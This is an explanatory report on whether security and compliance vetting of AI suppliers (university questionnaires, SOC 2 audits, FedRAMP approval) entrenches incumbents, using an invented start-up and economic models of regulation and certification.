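# Safety vetting requirements and the entrenchment of established AI providers

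## How institutions vet AI suppliers, and who the incumbents are

Before a school, government agency or large company lets its people use an AI product, it usually vets the supplier. Vetting covers how well the supplier protects its systems (security), what it does with the data it receives (privacy), and whether it follows the laws that bind the buyer (compliance). Institutions vetted software suppliers long before chatbots existed, and most of the forms and audits that AI firms now face come from the process for buying ordinary cloud services.

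An incumbent is a supplier that already holds approvals, contracts or customers in a market, and an entrant is one trying to sell there without them. Critics of vetting argue that it favors incumbents because, even if a review costs both about the same, the incumbent has already paid and the entrant has not. Defenders answer that buyers with no way to check an unfamiliar supplier would choose a well-known one, so a passed review may be an unknown firm's most useful asset.

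### One start-up and three buyers

Redpen is an invented company of twelve people with one product, an AI writing tutor that comments on drafts students paste in. Redpen pays an outside developer for each comment the developer's model generates, and it rents storage for the drafts from a cloud host. It wants to sell to a state university, a federal agency whose staff write letters to the public, and an insurance company with 20,000 employees.

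An enthusiastic writing instructor can help get Redpen selected, but the company must still pass the university's audit. In *Trust, Because You Can't Verify*, Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven US universities about how they buy teaching software. One said that the university usually chooses a tool and negotiates features and price before handing the purchase to the procurement office, where the audit begins. Three of the 13 also mentioned a supplier's longevity, which a two-year-old company cannot demonstrate through paperwork.

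The security office first assesses the tool's risk from the data it holds and the systems it connects to. Redpen stores essays with students' names on them, so it should expect a closer review. It will probably receive a security questionnaire, a standard list of questions about a supplier's own practices. American universities commonly use the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT) from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education. It covers security, privacy, compliance and accessibility for disabled users in about 300 questions, by Kelso and colleagues' count. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* advises suppliers to answer every question that applies to their product and to update the answers at least once a year. Each university scores the answers against its own policies and risk tolerance, so a supplier can pass at one university and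 fail at another with the same answers.

The university may also want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls over customer data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the standard, and TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* lists its five headings as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Redpen would choose the accountant and pay the fee. A "Type 1" report covers the controls on a single date, while a "Type 2" report covers how they worked over a period of months. EDUCAUSE tells suppliers that most universities will accept a recent Type 2 report as authoritative.

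The data privacy agreement is a contract that limits what Redpen may do with student data. It specifies who owns the essays, whether Redpen may sell them or train a model on them, and when Redpen must delete them.

A university's security office can reject a supplier's answers, and its lawyers can reject the contract. One leader told Kelso and colleagues that a data agreement that doesn't meet the university's standards "will be a stopper for the acquisition". At another of the seven universities in the study, the state government had supplied five questions, and the university rejects any supplier that can't answer yes to all of them. Instructors can bypass these checks by buying a subscription without telling anyone. The interviewee who described the five questions had seen departments pay $40 a month for cloud software that never went through purchasing.

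The federal agency has less freedom. According to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page, law and White House budget policy require it to follow the processes of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) when it uses cloud services in its information systems. A FedRAMP approval certifies that a cloud service has completed the programme's security review, and other agencies can reuse the results. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme now calls this approval a "FedRAMP Certification" because too many people took the old term, "authorization", to mean an acceptance of risk on behalf of the whole government.

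Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched in June, each agency must still complete its own Authorization to Operate, in which a senior official accepts the risk of running a particular system. Redpen therefore needs approval from both FedRAMP and the agency, and the agency's official can later withdraw the agency's approval if monitoring reports look bad. The rules give Redpen some protection against endless questions, because an agency may demand material beyond what FedRAMP requires only if its head, or the head's delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. That protection helps a firm that already holds an approval, but most of the money and time goes into getting the first one.

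The insurer mostly makes its own rules. Its security team will probably ask for the SOC 2 report, its lawyers will want a data privacy agreement (usually called a data processing agreement), and its purchasing department will look at the price and Redpen's finances. Any of them, or the manager whose budget pays for the purchase, can hold up the sale.

Redpen may also lose before anyone opens a file. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of those companies, 65% preferred an incumbent's product where one was available, with executives citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. Only simpler procurement is plainly about vetting. The firm has invested in OpenAI, and the executives came from a hand-picked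 panel of companies already using AI, so the 65% is a rough guide to large companies in general.

### Checks on data and checks on behaviour

Nearly everything the three buyers ask Redpen concerns data, including where drafts are stored, who can open them, how quickly Redpen would detect a breach, and whether essays are used for training. A separate set of questions concerns the tutor's behaviour, such as whether it writes the essay for the student, invents sources, marks down the English of second-language writers, or responds badly when an essay is about suicide. Redpen could answer the data questions well even if its tutor behaves badly, because encrypting a stored essay doesn't affect the advice a student gets about it.

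The questionnaires, audits and approvals grew up around data. Version 4 of the HECVAT does include questions on AI, but a federal example gives a better idea of where officials have put the weight. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began to give priority to conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and role-based access;
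- guarantee that customer data stays separate and protected;
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
- be on the government's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that opened in 2025, within two months.

No condition on the list concerns accuracy, bias or how the model behaves. The conditions governed entry to the queue for review, and the review itself also assessed cloud security.

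### Three layers of the market

A careful reviewer will also examine the firms Redpen depends on. Five of the leaders in the study by Kelso and colleagues worried about breaches at their suppliers' own suppliers, and the FedRAMP rules advise agencies to consider the outside services a product uses. For an AI product, those services belong to some of the largest companies in the world. The market has three layers: cloud hosts rent out computers and storage, model developers build the models, and application makers turn models into products for a particular job. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's worldwide market shares for cloud hosts, and the Andreessen Horowitz survey provides figures for the other two layers.

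| Layer | Leading firms | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Amazon Web Services 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Share of world spending, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |
| Model developers | OpenAI 78%, Anthropic 44%, with Google gaining | Share of surveyed companies using the firm's models in production, January 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Application makers | Microsoft, with Microsoft 365 Copilot for chat and GitHub Copilot for coding; OpenAI's ChatGPT close behind in chat | Leading products among surveyed companies, January 2026 | Wang and colleagues |

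*2026* (2026), a November report by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, puts corporate spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. The percentages for model developers have probably changed since the January survey, although the top three are the same.

Some firms sell in more than one layer. Google sells in all three, Microsoft is both a host and the leading application maker, and OpenAI sells finished products as well as models. A firm can also be strong in one layer and new in another. Anthropic is an incumbent among model developers, but it entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers only in the third quarter of 2026, with 2% of the market.

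In 2025 OpenAI was an entrant in direct sales to the US government, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had held FedRAMP approvals for their clouds for years. That August, ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, became the first product on FedRAMP's AI priority list. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x approval at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the interface programmers use to access its models, though each agency still had to make its own decision.

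OpenAI was an unusual entrant, though, because it could show demand from more than five major agencies before it had the approval. It now offers agencies its service with no seat fees and a 50% discount on eligible usage. Redpen has no such demand and could not survive matching the discount. Compared with Redpen, OpenAI is an incumbent, and ChatGPT can also comment on a draft letter. A reform that lets OpenAI compete with Microsoft may therefore make federal buying considerably more open while leaving Redpen no better off, or worse off. Redpen would itself be the incumbent among university writing tutors if fifty campuses approved it and a rival then arrived with no approvals.

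### Concentration and lock-in

Whether a market has closed up around its incumbents is partly a matter of measurement. Concentration is how far a market's sales lie with a few firms. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so large shares count for more. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, while one firm with 70% and three with 10% each score 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. The index runs from near zero, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. When US competition authorities judge mergers, they consider a market moderately concentrated from 1,000 to 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) page.

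The shares that Haranas lists for cloud hosts give an HHI of roughly 1,350, which is in the moderate band. Model developers are much more concentrated. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI received about 56% of what the surveyed companies spent on models. That share alone contributes 3,136 (56 squared) to the index, which puts it far above the upper threshold whatever the other firms hold. The sample is small, a year old and limited to large companies, so the figure describes those buyers better than the market as a whole.

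A supplier's market share depends on how the market is defined. Amazon's 26% is a worldwide share, and its share of sales to US agencies could be quite different. A high concentration index also doesn't prove that vetting concentrated the market, since the cost of training a model, a well-known brand, or a better product can have the same effect.

Lock-in is a single buyer's inability to leave a supplier without high cost or disruption. Suppose the university does buy Redpen. After three years, instructors have built their assignments around the tutor, Redpen stores the drafts, and the tutor connects to the system that records grades. Leaving would mean moving all of that, retraining the staff, and vetting a replacement. The slow review that once kept Redpen out would now help protect it from competitors. A market can have a low HHI even if every buyer is locked in to a different supplier.

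Evidence is mixed on how locked in companies are to their AI suppliers. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising and that many companies still run older OpenAI models because they adopted them early and the models work well enough. But in the same survey, the share of companies using or testing three or more model families had risen from 68% to 81% in less than a year. A company that already has contracts with three developers can move work between them without vetting a new one, but it is less clear that it would consider a fourth.

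The dispute over vetting is about whether it gives incumbents an advantage beyond those they would have anyway, and whether institutions that vet their suppliers suffer fewer breaches and misuses of data than they otherwise would. Market shares are relevant to the first question but have almost no bearing on the second. If vetting favours incumbents without protecting anyone, there is little case for it. If it does both, the argument is about how much competition to give up for a given amount of safety, and whether a cheaper review could protect buyers equally well.

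## Why a fixed cost of review weighs more on small suppliers

Seeking federal approval makes sense for Redpen only if its profit on federal sales covers the cost of the reviews. Written as an inequality, selling to a group of buyers pays if

m·R·T ≥ F + A·T + n·v

The left side is the profit from selling, and the right side is what the supplier spends on vetting:

- R is the supplier's yearly revenue from buyers who require the review.
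- m is its margin, the share of that revenue left after the cost of serving those buyers. For Redpen that cost is mostly model fees and storage.
- T is the number of years it expects to go on selling.
- F is the one-off cost of passing, including consultants, the outside assessor and changes to the product.
- A is the yearly cost of keeping the approval.
- n is the number of buyers, and v is what the supplier spends on each buyer's own review.

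F and A make up the fixed cost of review. A firm pays them in full whether it sells to one agency or forty.

### One central review

Suppose approval costs Redpen $2m to obtain and $1m a year to keep. Redpen plans over three years, keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before paying for the review, and faces no further reviews by individual agencies. (These figures are invented, and FedRAMP's actual costs differ.) The review costs $5m over the three years, so Redpen needs $12.5m of federal sales in that time to break even. That is about $4.2m a year, or about 11,600 federal employees at $360 a year each. At that level of sales, Redpen spends 40% of its revenue, its entire margin, on the review, while a supplier that sells agencies $100m over the same period spends 5%.

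A firm that holds the approval has spent its $2m and can't get it back, so its decision to stay depends only on the upkeep. It needs $7.5m of sales over three years to justify staying. If the market has room for one more supplier with sales between $7.5m and $12.5m over that period, an approved firm will stay and an unapproved firm won't apply.

The approved firm can also charge less. On $12.5m of sales, it spends $7.5m serving customers and $3m on upkeep, so it could cut its price by 16% and still break even. Redpen would lose $2m if it matched that price. The price the incumbent needs today doesn't depend on what it once paid for its own approval, though because of that payment it may have had no advantage over its whole life.

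Delay and the risk of failing widen the gap. If d is the number of years spent waiting and p is the chance of passing, the condition becomes

p·[(m·R − A)·(T − d) − n·v] ≥ F

This assumes that the supplier pays F even if it fails, and that upkeep and the buyers' own reviews start only after it passes.

| Supplier | Federal sales needed per year |
|---|---|
| Already approved | $2.5m |
| New, certain to pass at once | $4.2m |
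| New, certain to pass after a year | $5.0m |
| New, even chance of passing after a year | $7.5m |

The table leaves out wages during the wait. If Redpen had no other customers, paying twelve people $150,000 each for a year would add $1.8m, nearly as much as the application costs. A company with other income can cover those wages, and one with twenty products can expect its passes and failures to average out, but a single failure could put Redpen out of business.

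### Separate reviews by each buyer

Universities have no central review that all of them must accept. Suppose each university's review costs Redpen $10,000 in staff time and legal fees, and each contract is worth $15,000 a year. At a 40% margin, a contract brings in $6,000 a year, so Redpen needs 20 months to recover the cost of the review. If the university leaves after one year, Redpen loses $4,000.

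Adding customers doesn't help a supplier recover the cost of each review faster, because revenue and review costs both rise with the number of customers. A supplier with $150,000 contracts recovers the same $10,000 in two months, so the disadvantage comes from having small contracts, and a large company with a cheap product would share it. A supplier that the university has already reviewed pays little or none of this cost at renewal.

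A shared questionnaire such as the HECVAT turns part of the per-customer cost v into the fixed cost F, since Redpen can write its answers once and send them to everyone. A full central approval would move more of the cost into F, but at $5m it would save a supplier money only if it replaced more than 500 separate $10,000 reviews. A firm with a handful of customers is better off without it, unless the approval also brings in buyers who would otherwise stay away.

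### Why an incumbent might want the review

This argument does not depend on incumbents having asked for vetting, or even liking it. But in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that established firms usually do ask for regulation and get most of the benefit. "As a rule," he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry."

Stigler argued that an industry with political influence prefers control over entry to a cash subsidy, because existing firms would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer. His main example was US oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. He also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

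Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were tighter where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed most directly with trains there. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. Together, these three factors explained about half the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But keeping heavy trucks off weak roads also serves the public, so his test found that the limits protected the public as well as the railways.

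A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article on regulation lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman makes a milder argument, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and many small banks closed under the costs of the 2010 US banking reforms. Peltzman's version is more useful for vetting because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

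In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a rule of this kind is profitable for a dominant firm. A firm that tries to ruin its competitors by selling below cost loses money immediately and may never recover it. Raising competitors' costs avoids this loss and can be profitable even if the competitors survive, because they produce less and the dominant firm can charge more. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

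In their model, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge at its existing output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. The $5m review would cost an incumbent with a million users $5 per user, while a rival with 20,000 users would have to spend $250 per user. If the rival gives up and the incumbent can then charge each user $6 more without losing any users, the incumbent gains $1m after paying for its own review.

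The model doesn't fit vetting perfectly. The later *Raising rivals fixed costs* describes it as a model of variable costs, which rise with each unit sold and so feed directly into prices. A review is mostly a fixed cost, so it affects prices only if it makes some firms leave or stay away. It should have little effect where several approved suppliers already compete hard. Salop and Scheffman also allow that buyers may gain despite a higher price if the rule makes the product worth more to them. Vetting could do that if buyers can't otherwise tell a careful supplier from a careless one.

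### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how badly a market can work when only sellers know the quality of what they are selling. In a dollar version of his example, used cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $450 to a buyer, and at every other price it is also worth less than the price. No cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

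A university choosing a writing tutor such as Redpen has much the same difficulty. It can see how Redpen comments on an essay but not how Redpen's staff handle passwords. If Redpen spends heavily on security and a competitor doesn't, the university sees two similar products and will probably take the cheaper one. Careful firms then have less reason to spend on security, or to sell to universities at all.

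Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the remedies. A brand name lets customers punish a company for a bad product by refusing its other products, and the company can put an established name on a new product. Brand names therefore favour incumbents, while certification offers an unknown firm a substitute for an established name. Akerlof warned, however, that the institutions that solve the problem may themselves concentrate power.

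There is some evidence that certificates work this way. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) examines changes in sellers' certification status on eBay's British site, which came close to a natural experiment. The "top rated seller" badge had a larger effect for sellers with shorter records and in categories where few others had it. If the same holds for software, a SOC 2 report is worth more to Redpen than to Microsoft, and worth less once every competitor has one.

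A certificate can be voluntary, but much vetting sets a minimum that a supplier must meet to sell at all. Leland found in 1979 that such minimum standards can make buyers and sellers better off overall in a number of markets where buyers can't observe quality. He also warned that a profession or industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a standard may or may not help, and concluded that hidden quality alone isn't enough to justify one. Leland's warning fits SOC 2 awkwardly because the accountants behind it earn a fee from every examination, so their interest in a demanding standard differs from that of an incumbent software company.

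A minimum standard might increase competition among the firms that meet it. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that compete on quality and price, where better quality requires a larger fixed cost. A standard forces low-quality sellers to improve, which makes their products more like the better ones and sharpens price competition. The high-quality sellers then improve too, to stay ahead. Ronnen found that a well-chosen standard leaves society better off, and the case is stronger for safety products, which also benefit people other than the buyer. Security probably belongs in that group, because a breach at one supplier can expose students who never chose its product.

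However, this result depends on firms competing on price. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed only that assumption, so that firms competed over how much to sell, and found that even a mild standard made society worse off. Application makers can usually add customers quickly and compete on price, so they are closer to Ronnen's case, while model developers short of computing power may be closer to Valletti's.

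Ronnen's argument also concerns money spent on better quality. Students get some protection if Redpen spends $200,000 encrypting its drafts, but no new protection if it spends the same amount documenting encryption it already had, although the buyer learns something it could not see before. F includes both kinds of spending, and a review that is mostly paperwork has the disadvantages of a minimum standard without much of the benefit.

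### A stricter badge on eBay

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) tested how making a certificate harder to get affects entry. In September 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge. To earn the new badge, sellers needed at least 100 transactions and $3,000 of sales over the past year, on top of the old requirements, and had to keep complaints and low ratings below strict limits. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%.

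The new rules were the same across the site, but they affected some product categories much more than others. Hui and colleagues applied them to the sellers in about 400 categories who held badges in the month before the change. They calculated the share in each category who would lose their badges, which ranged from under 10% to about 50%. They then compared how entry changed in the hard-hit categories with how it changed in the others.

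Entry rose in the categories hit hardest by tougher certification, which suggests that the change did not simply keep newcomers out. For every 10% larger drop in the share of badged sellers, 1.2% more sellers entered over the first three months. The effect was about half as large over six months and disappeared after that. The quality of entrants, measured by the share of all their transactions that earned positive feedback, also rose and was still higher in months seven to twelve.

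Hui and colleagues attribute the rise to what buyers infer from a missing badge. Almost any decent seller had a badge under the lax rules, so a seller without one looked bad. Once the rules became strict, many decent sellers had no badge, and buyers became more willing to pay sellers without one. Relative prices rose by about 3% for sellers who had no badge before or after the change, and by about 5% for those who kept theirs. The theory predicts more entry at the top and bottom of the quality range and less in the middle, but the change in the data is statistically clear only at the top.

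The study is encouraging for defenders of vetting, but it gives Redpen little reassurance. An eBay seller without a badge could keep trading, whereas a supplier without a required approval can't sell to the agency at all. eBay awarded badges using its own records, so sellers faced nothing like a $2m application. Only 13% of the entrants were new to eBay. The rest were existing sellers moving into another category, and some already had a badge. In federal software, the equivalent would be a firm like Microsoft adding a product. The published version, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023), focuses more on the spread of quality and the behaviour of incumbents than on entry.

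A higher standard isn't always better. In an interview for the American Economic Association's summary *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui suggested that a ride-hailing platform might do well to lower its standard, because passengers need an acceptable driver more than an excellent one. An agency that wants help with routine letters may be in a similar position.

### Compliance costs by size of firm

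If fixed costs were all that mattered, the burden of regulation would fall steadily as firms grew. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) tested this across the US economy in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They rated 19,636 descriptions of work tasks from a government database by how closely each related to complying with rules. They combined these ratings with pay and job data for about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

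The burden, measured as a share of wages, rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then declined. Firms near the peak spent a share 47% higher than the smallest firms did and 18% higher than the largest. The published version by Trebbi and Zhang gives the same figures. By this measure the smallest firms had the lightest burden, and the largest firms' burden was about 25% higher than theirs.

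Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two reasons why compliance costs, relative to a firm's size, rise and then fall as it grows. Many rules exempt small firms or require less of them, so a growing firm takes on new duties as it passes each threshold. Beyond about 500 employees, a firm begins to benefit from spreading fixed costs, because it can give compliance to specialists who serve the whole company. They found no sign that differences in enforcement mattered much. The same pattern appears when they compare a firm with itself at different sizes, though it is weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

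The finding is a real problem for the claim that regulation in general falls hardest on the smallest businesses, but it is less informative about vetting. The measure leaves out the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system, which is much of F, and work that firms buy from outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. Surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues put outside advice at only 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing, but Redpen, with twelve people, would buy most of its compliance work from outside. The data also cover only existing firms, so they miss start-ups that gave up because of the cost of entry.

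Exemptions also work differently when a buyer sets the rule. Redpen's university decides how closely to review a tool based on the data it holds, and a breach at a twelve-person company exposes the same essays as a breach at a large one. Redpen may therefore not get the exemptions that reduce the burden on small firms elsewhere. Most direct evidence on how data rules affect market shares comes from studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

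### Licensing the model developers

The same theories apply to a dispute among model developers about government rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities. Critics saw this as an example of Stigler's theory, because an industry leader was asking the state to control entry. Altman answered that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers.

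Later proposals have drawn the same charge. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes two from September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in development and a narrow antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss safety, and OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival developer Cohere, replied that such plans would let "market-dominant" laboratories "define the rules and safety standards". Gomez has an obvious interest in saying so, but Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, who as an investor in Anthropic stands to gain if it does well, also warned of an oligopoly.

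Defenders of vetting requirements can cite laws in force in 2026 that place more duties on developers of models trained with the most computation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with yearly revenue above $500m. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations and adds duties for its developer, although smaller developers of general-purpose models also have some documentation duties. Neither law requires a licence before release. US federal policy is looser still. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the president has endorsed a voluntary system in which companies police themselves,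 though the White House has said that reporting security incidents is "not optional".

Redpen trains no model, so these duties don't apply to it. The argument that the 2026 laws shut out small start-ups is therefore weak. Thresholds of this kind are common, and Stigler observed that small firms tend to get more from politics than their size would suggest. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

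The charge is more plausible for mid-sized challengers. A developer approaching $500m in revenue may be one of the few firms able to compete with OpenAI, and it takes on the full set of duties as it grows. In this it resembles the mid-sized firms that Trebbi and colleagues found to bear the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size. Even so, the entry condition suggests that paperwork alone won't stop it, since a $5m compliance bill would add 2.5% to the cost of a $200m training run.

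A true licence could do far more damage through the other two terms, delay and the risk of refusal, because a model may be obsolete after waiting a year for permission. In the United States, the executive branch has come closest to imposing one. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That gave officials power over the leading developers' own sales, which a firm seeking protection would be unlikely to want.

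Size thresholds also don't help when a rule favors one kind of product. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor every use or withdraw the model after release. A duty to do either would cost a closed developer little and could be impossible for an open one of any size, much like the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's example. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes this kind of accusation against Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models and did not sign an industry letter defending them in July. OpenAI and Google signed the letter a few days late. Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open-weight models.

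Mills also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, to start by early 2027. Leland's result suggests that such a body would set its standards too high. Its rules would be voluntary, but a procurement office could immediately add them to its questionnaire, and the thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act would not prevent a university from asking a developer with ten employees to meet them.

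## FedRAMP: what federal approval costs and which firms obtained it

Redpen's invented costs for federal approval, $2m to obtain it and $1m a year to keep it, are close to those FedRAMP's director reported in 2016 after asking four suppliers. Later estimates range from $300,000 to $3.7m, and none compares small suppliers with large ones. All these estimates cover the older process, which handled every approval until FedRAMP 20x opened in 2025.

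### The older process

*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sets out the formal steps for approval. Redpen would have gone through them roughly as follows.

1. Redpen chooses an impact level according to how much harm a breach or an outage could do: limited (low), serious (moderate) or severe (high). In April 2023 about 76% of the approvals in use at 24 major agencies were at the moderate level.
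2. It finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it. To look more attractive, it can first pay an assessor for a readiness report, which may earn it the label "FedRAMP Ready".
3. It rebuilds the parts of its product that don't meet federal requirements.
4. It writes a system security plan describing its controls. The blank template runs to more than 300 pages and a finished plan can exceed 800, according to Coalfire's *Securing Your Cloud Solutions*, a 2017 industry report.
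5. It pays a third-party assessor to test the controls, and draws up a plan for dealing with the weaknesses.
6. The agency reviews the whole package, asks for fixes and, if satisfied, issues its Authorization to Operate.
7. FedRAMP's own office reviews the assessor's work, may ask for more fixes, and lists the product as approved in its public Marketplace.
8. Redpen reports on its security every month and pays for a new assessment every year.

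The third step can require a supplier to build a second product. Eight of the 13 suppliers that GAO questioned found it slow and expensive to adapt services designed for commercial customers. Two had to change their encryption, and four had to run some security tools twice, once for commercial customers and once for agencies. FedRAMP (September 2025) conceded that its requirements had effectively forced suppliers to create government versions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it approved in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was such a version.

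Commercial software typically relies on dozens of outside services for tasks such as logging and error tracking. Any service that receives federal data needs its own approval, or the software vendor must stop using it. Redpen sends every draft to an outside model developer, so it would also have needed a developer that already had approval. A member of the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which advises the government on FedRAMP, complained in notes to a 2024 committee draft that this rule creates a small circle of approved suppliers who charge each other premium prices.

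Until 2024 a supplier could also apply to a Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. The board chose applicants partly by how much agencies already used them, so it was little help to newcomers. It approved about 12 services a year, a figure GSA official Anil Cheriyan confirmed at a July hearing, published as the House Oversight Committee's *To the Cloud! The Cloudy Role of FedRAMP in IT Modernization* (2019). Of the 217 services that gained or renewed approval from 2020 to 2022, 191 came through a sponsor. When the board's route closed, FedRAMP told at least one waiting supplier that sponsorship was "the only way" in until a replacement was ready, according to a House Oversight Committee letter (2024).

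### Why the sponsor rule was circular

Agencies were supposed to use only approved cloud services, but a service could usually get approval only if an agency already wanted it. Redpen would have had to persuade an agency to commit staff to a product that agency employees weren't yet allowed to use for their work. A demonstration might have helped, but a supplier that already worked with the agency had a large advantage.

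Four of the suppliers in GAO's study, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding a sponsor, and GAO heard of agencies that wanted a service but didn't want to pay to sponsor it. Five agencies estimated their sponsorship costs for GAO, and nearly all the estimates were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its average at about $380,000 across 27 services. If Redpen sold that department 500 seats at $360 each per year, sponsoring Redpen at that average would cost the department more than two years of subscriptions.

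The sponsor's work continued after approval, because FedRAMP's *CSP Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* leaves the monitoring of a sponsored service to the agency that approved it, or to the agencies using it jointly. Cheriyan said in 2019 that agencies hesitated to sponsor services "because they may feel they own the liabilities", as HSToday reported. Other agencies could then reuse the approval for much less, so each had a reason to wait for another to sponsor first. In a 2024 comment that FedRAMP later reprinted, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, wrote that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. When Congress asked how to encourage more sponsors, Cheriyan (2019), in *Questions for Mr. Anil Cheriyan*, said that GSA was still exploring the matter and suggested training, shared reviews and pooled resources.

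Agencies did not always follow the rule. Nine told the White House budget office that they were using unapproved services in the first quarter of fiscal 2023. Veterans Affairs and the Treasury told GAO that they had also used them, in some cases because the service met a special need or was older than FedRAMP.

Sponsorship also helped suppliers. Virtru, a data-protection company, won approval with the Federal Communications Commission as its sponsor. Its co-founder, Ackerly (2019), said in *Testimony to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee* that the expense would have been harder to justify without an interested agency, because a sponsor gave Virtru some prospect of earning it back. In the entry condition, a sponsor makes R more certain before the supplier spends F.

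A programme can offer that benefit without requiring a sponsor. StateRAMP, a similar programme for state governments, opened its certification to companies without a government partner, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP, StateRAMP cultivate small biz providers* (2023).

### What approval cost

The 2016 figures come from Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, who interviewed four suppliers. Ehlinger's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized* reports Goodrich's breakdown. Coalfire, which describes itself as the largest provider of FedRAMP services, estimated the cost for a typical software product in 2017. Ackerly gave Virtru's total cost. Eight of GAO's 13 suppliers reported figures.

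| Source | Suppliers | Cost of first approval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehlinger | 4 | Median $2.25m, from just under $500,000 to just over $4m | Engineering and process |
| Coalfire | Typical software service | $350,000 to $865,000 | Process only |
| Ackerly | 1 | About $1.6m | Total cost to Virtru |
| GAO | 8 | $300,000 to $3.7m, about $12.4m in all | Differs by supplier |

Goodrich's suppliers spent an average of $1m on engineering, $400,000 on documents, $500,000 on the assessor and $250,000 on the joint board's review. He expected monitoring to cost another $1m a year. Redpen would need about $13.1m of federal sales over three years to break even using his figures, up from $12.5m using the invented ones.

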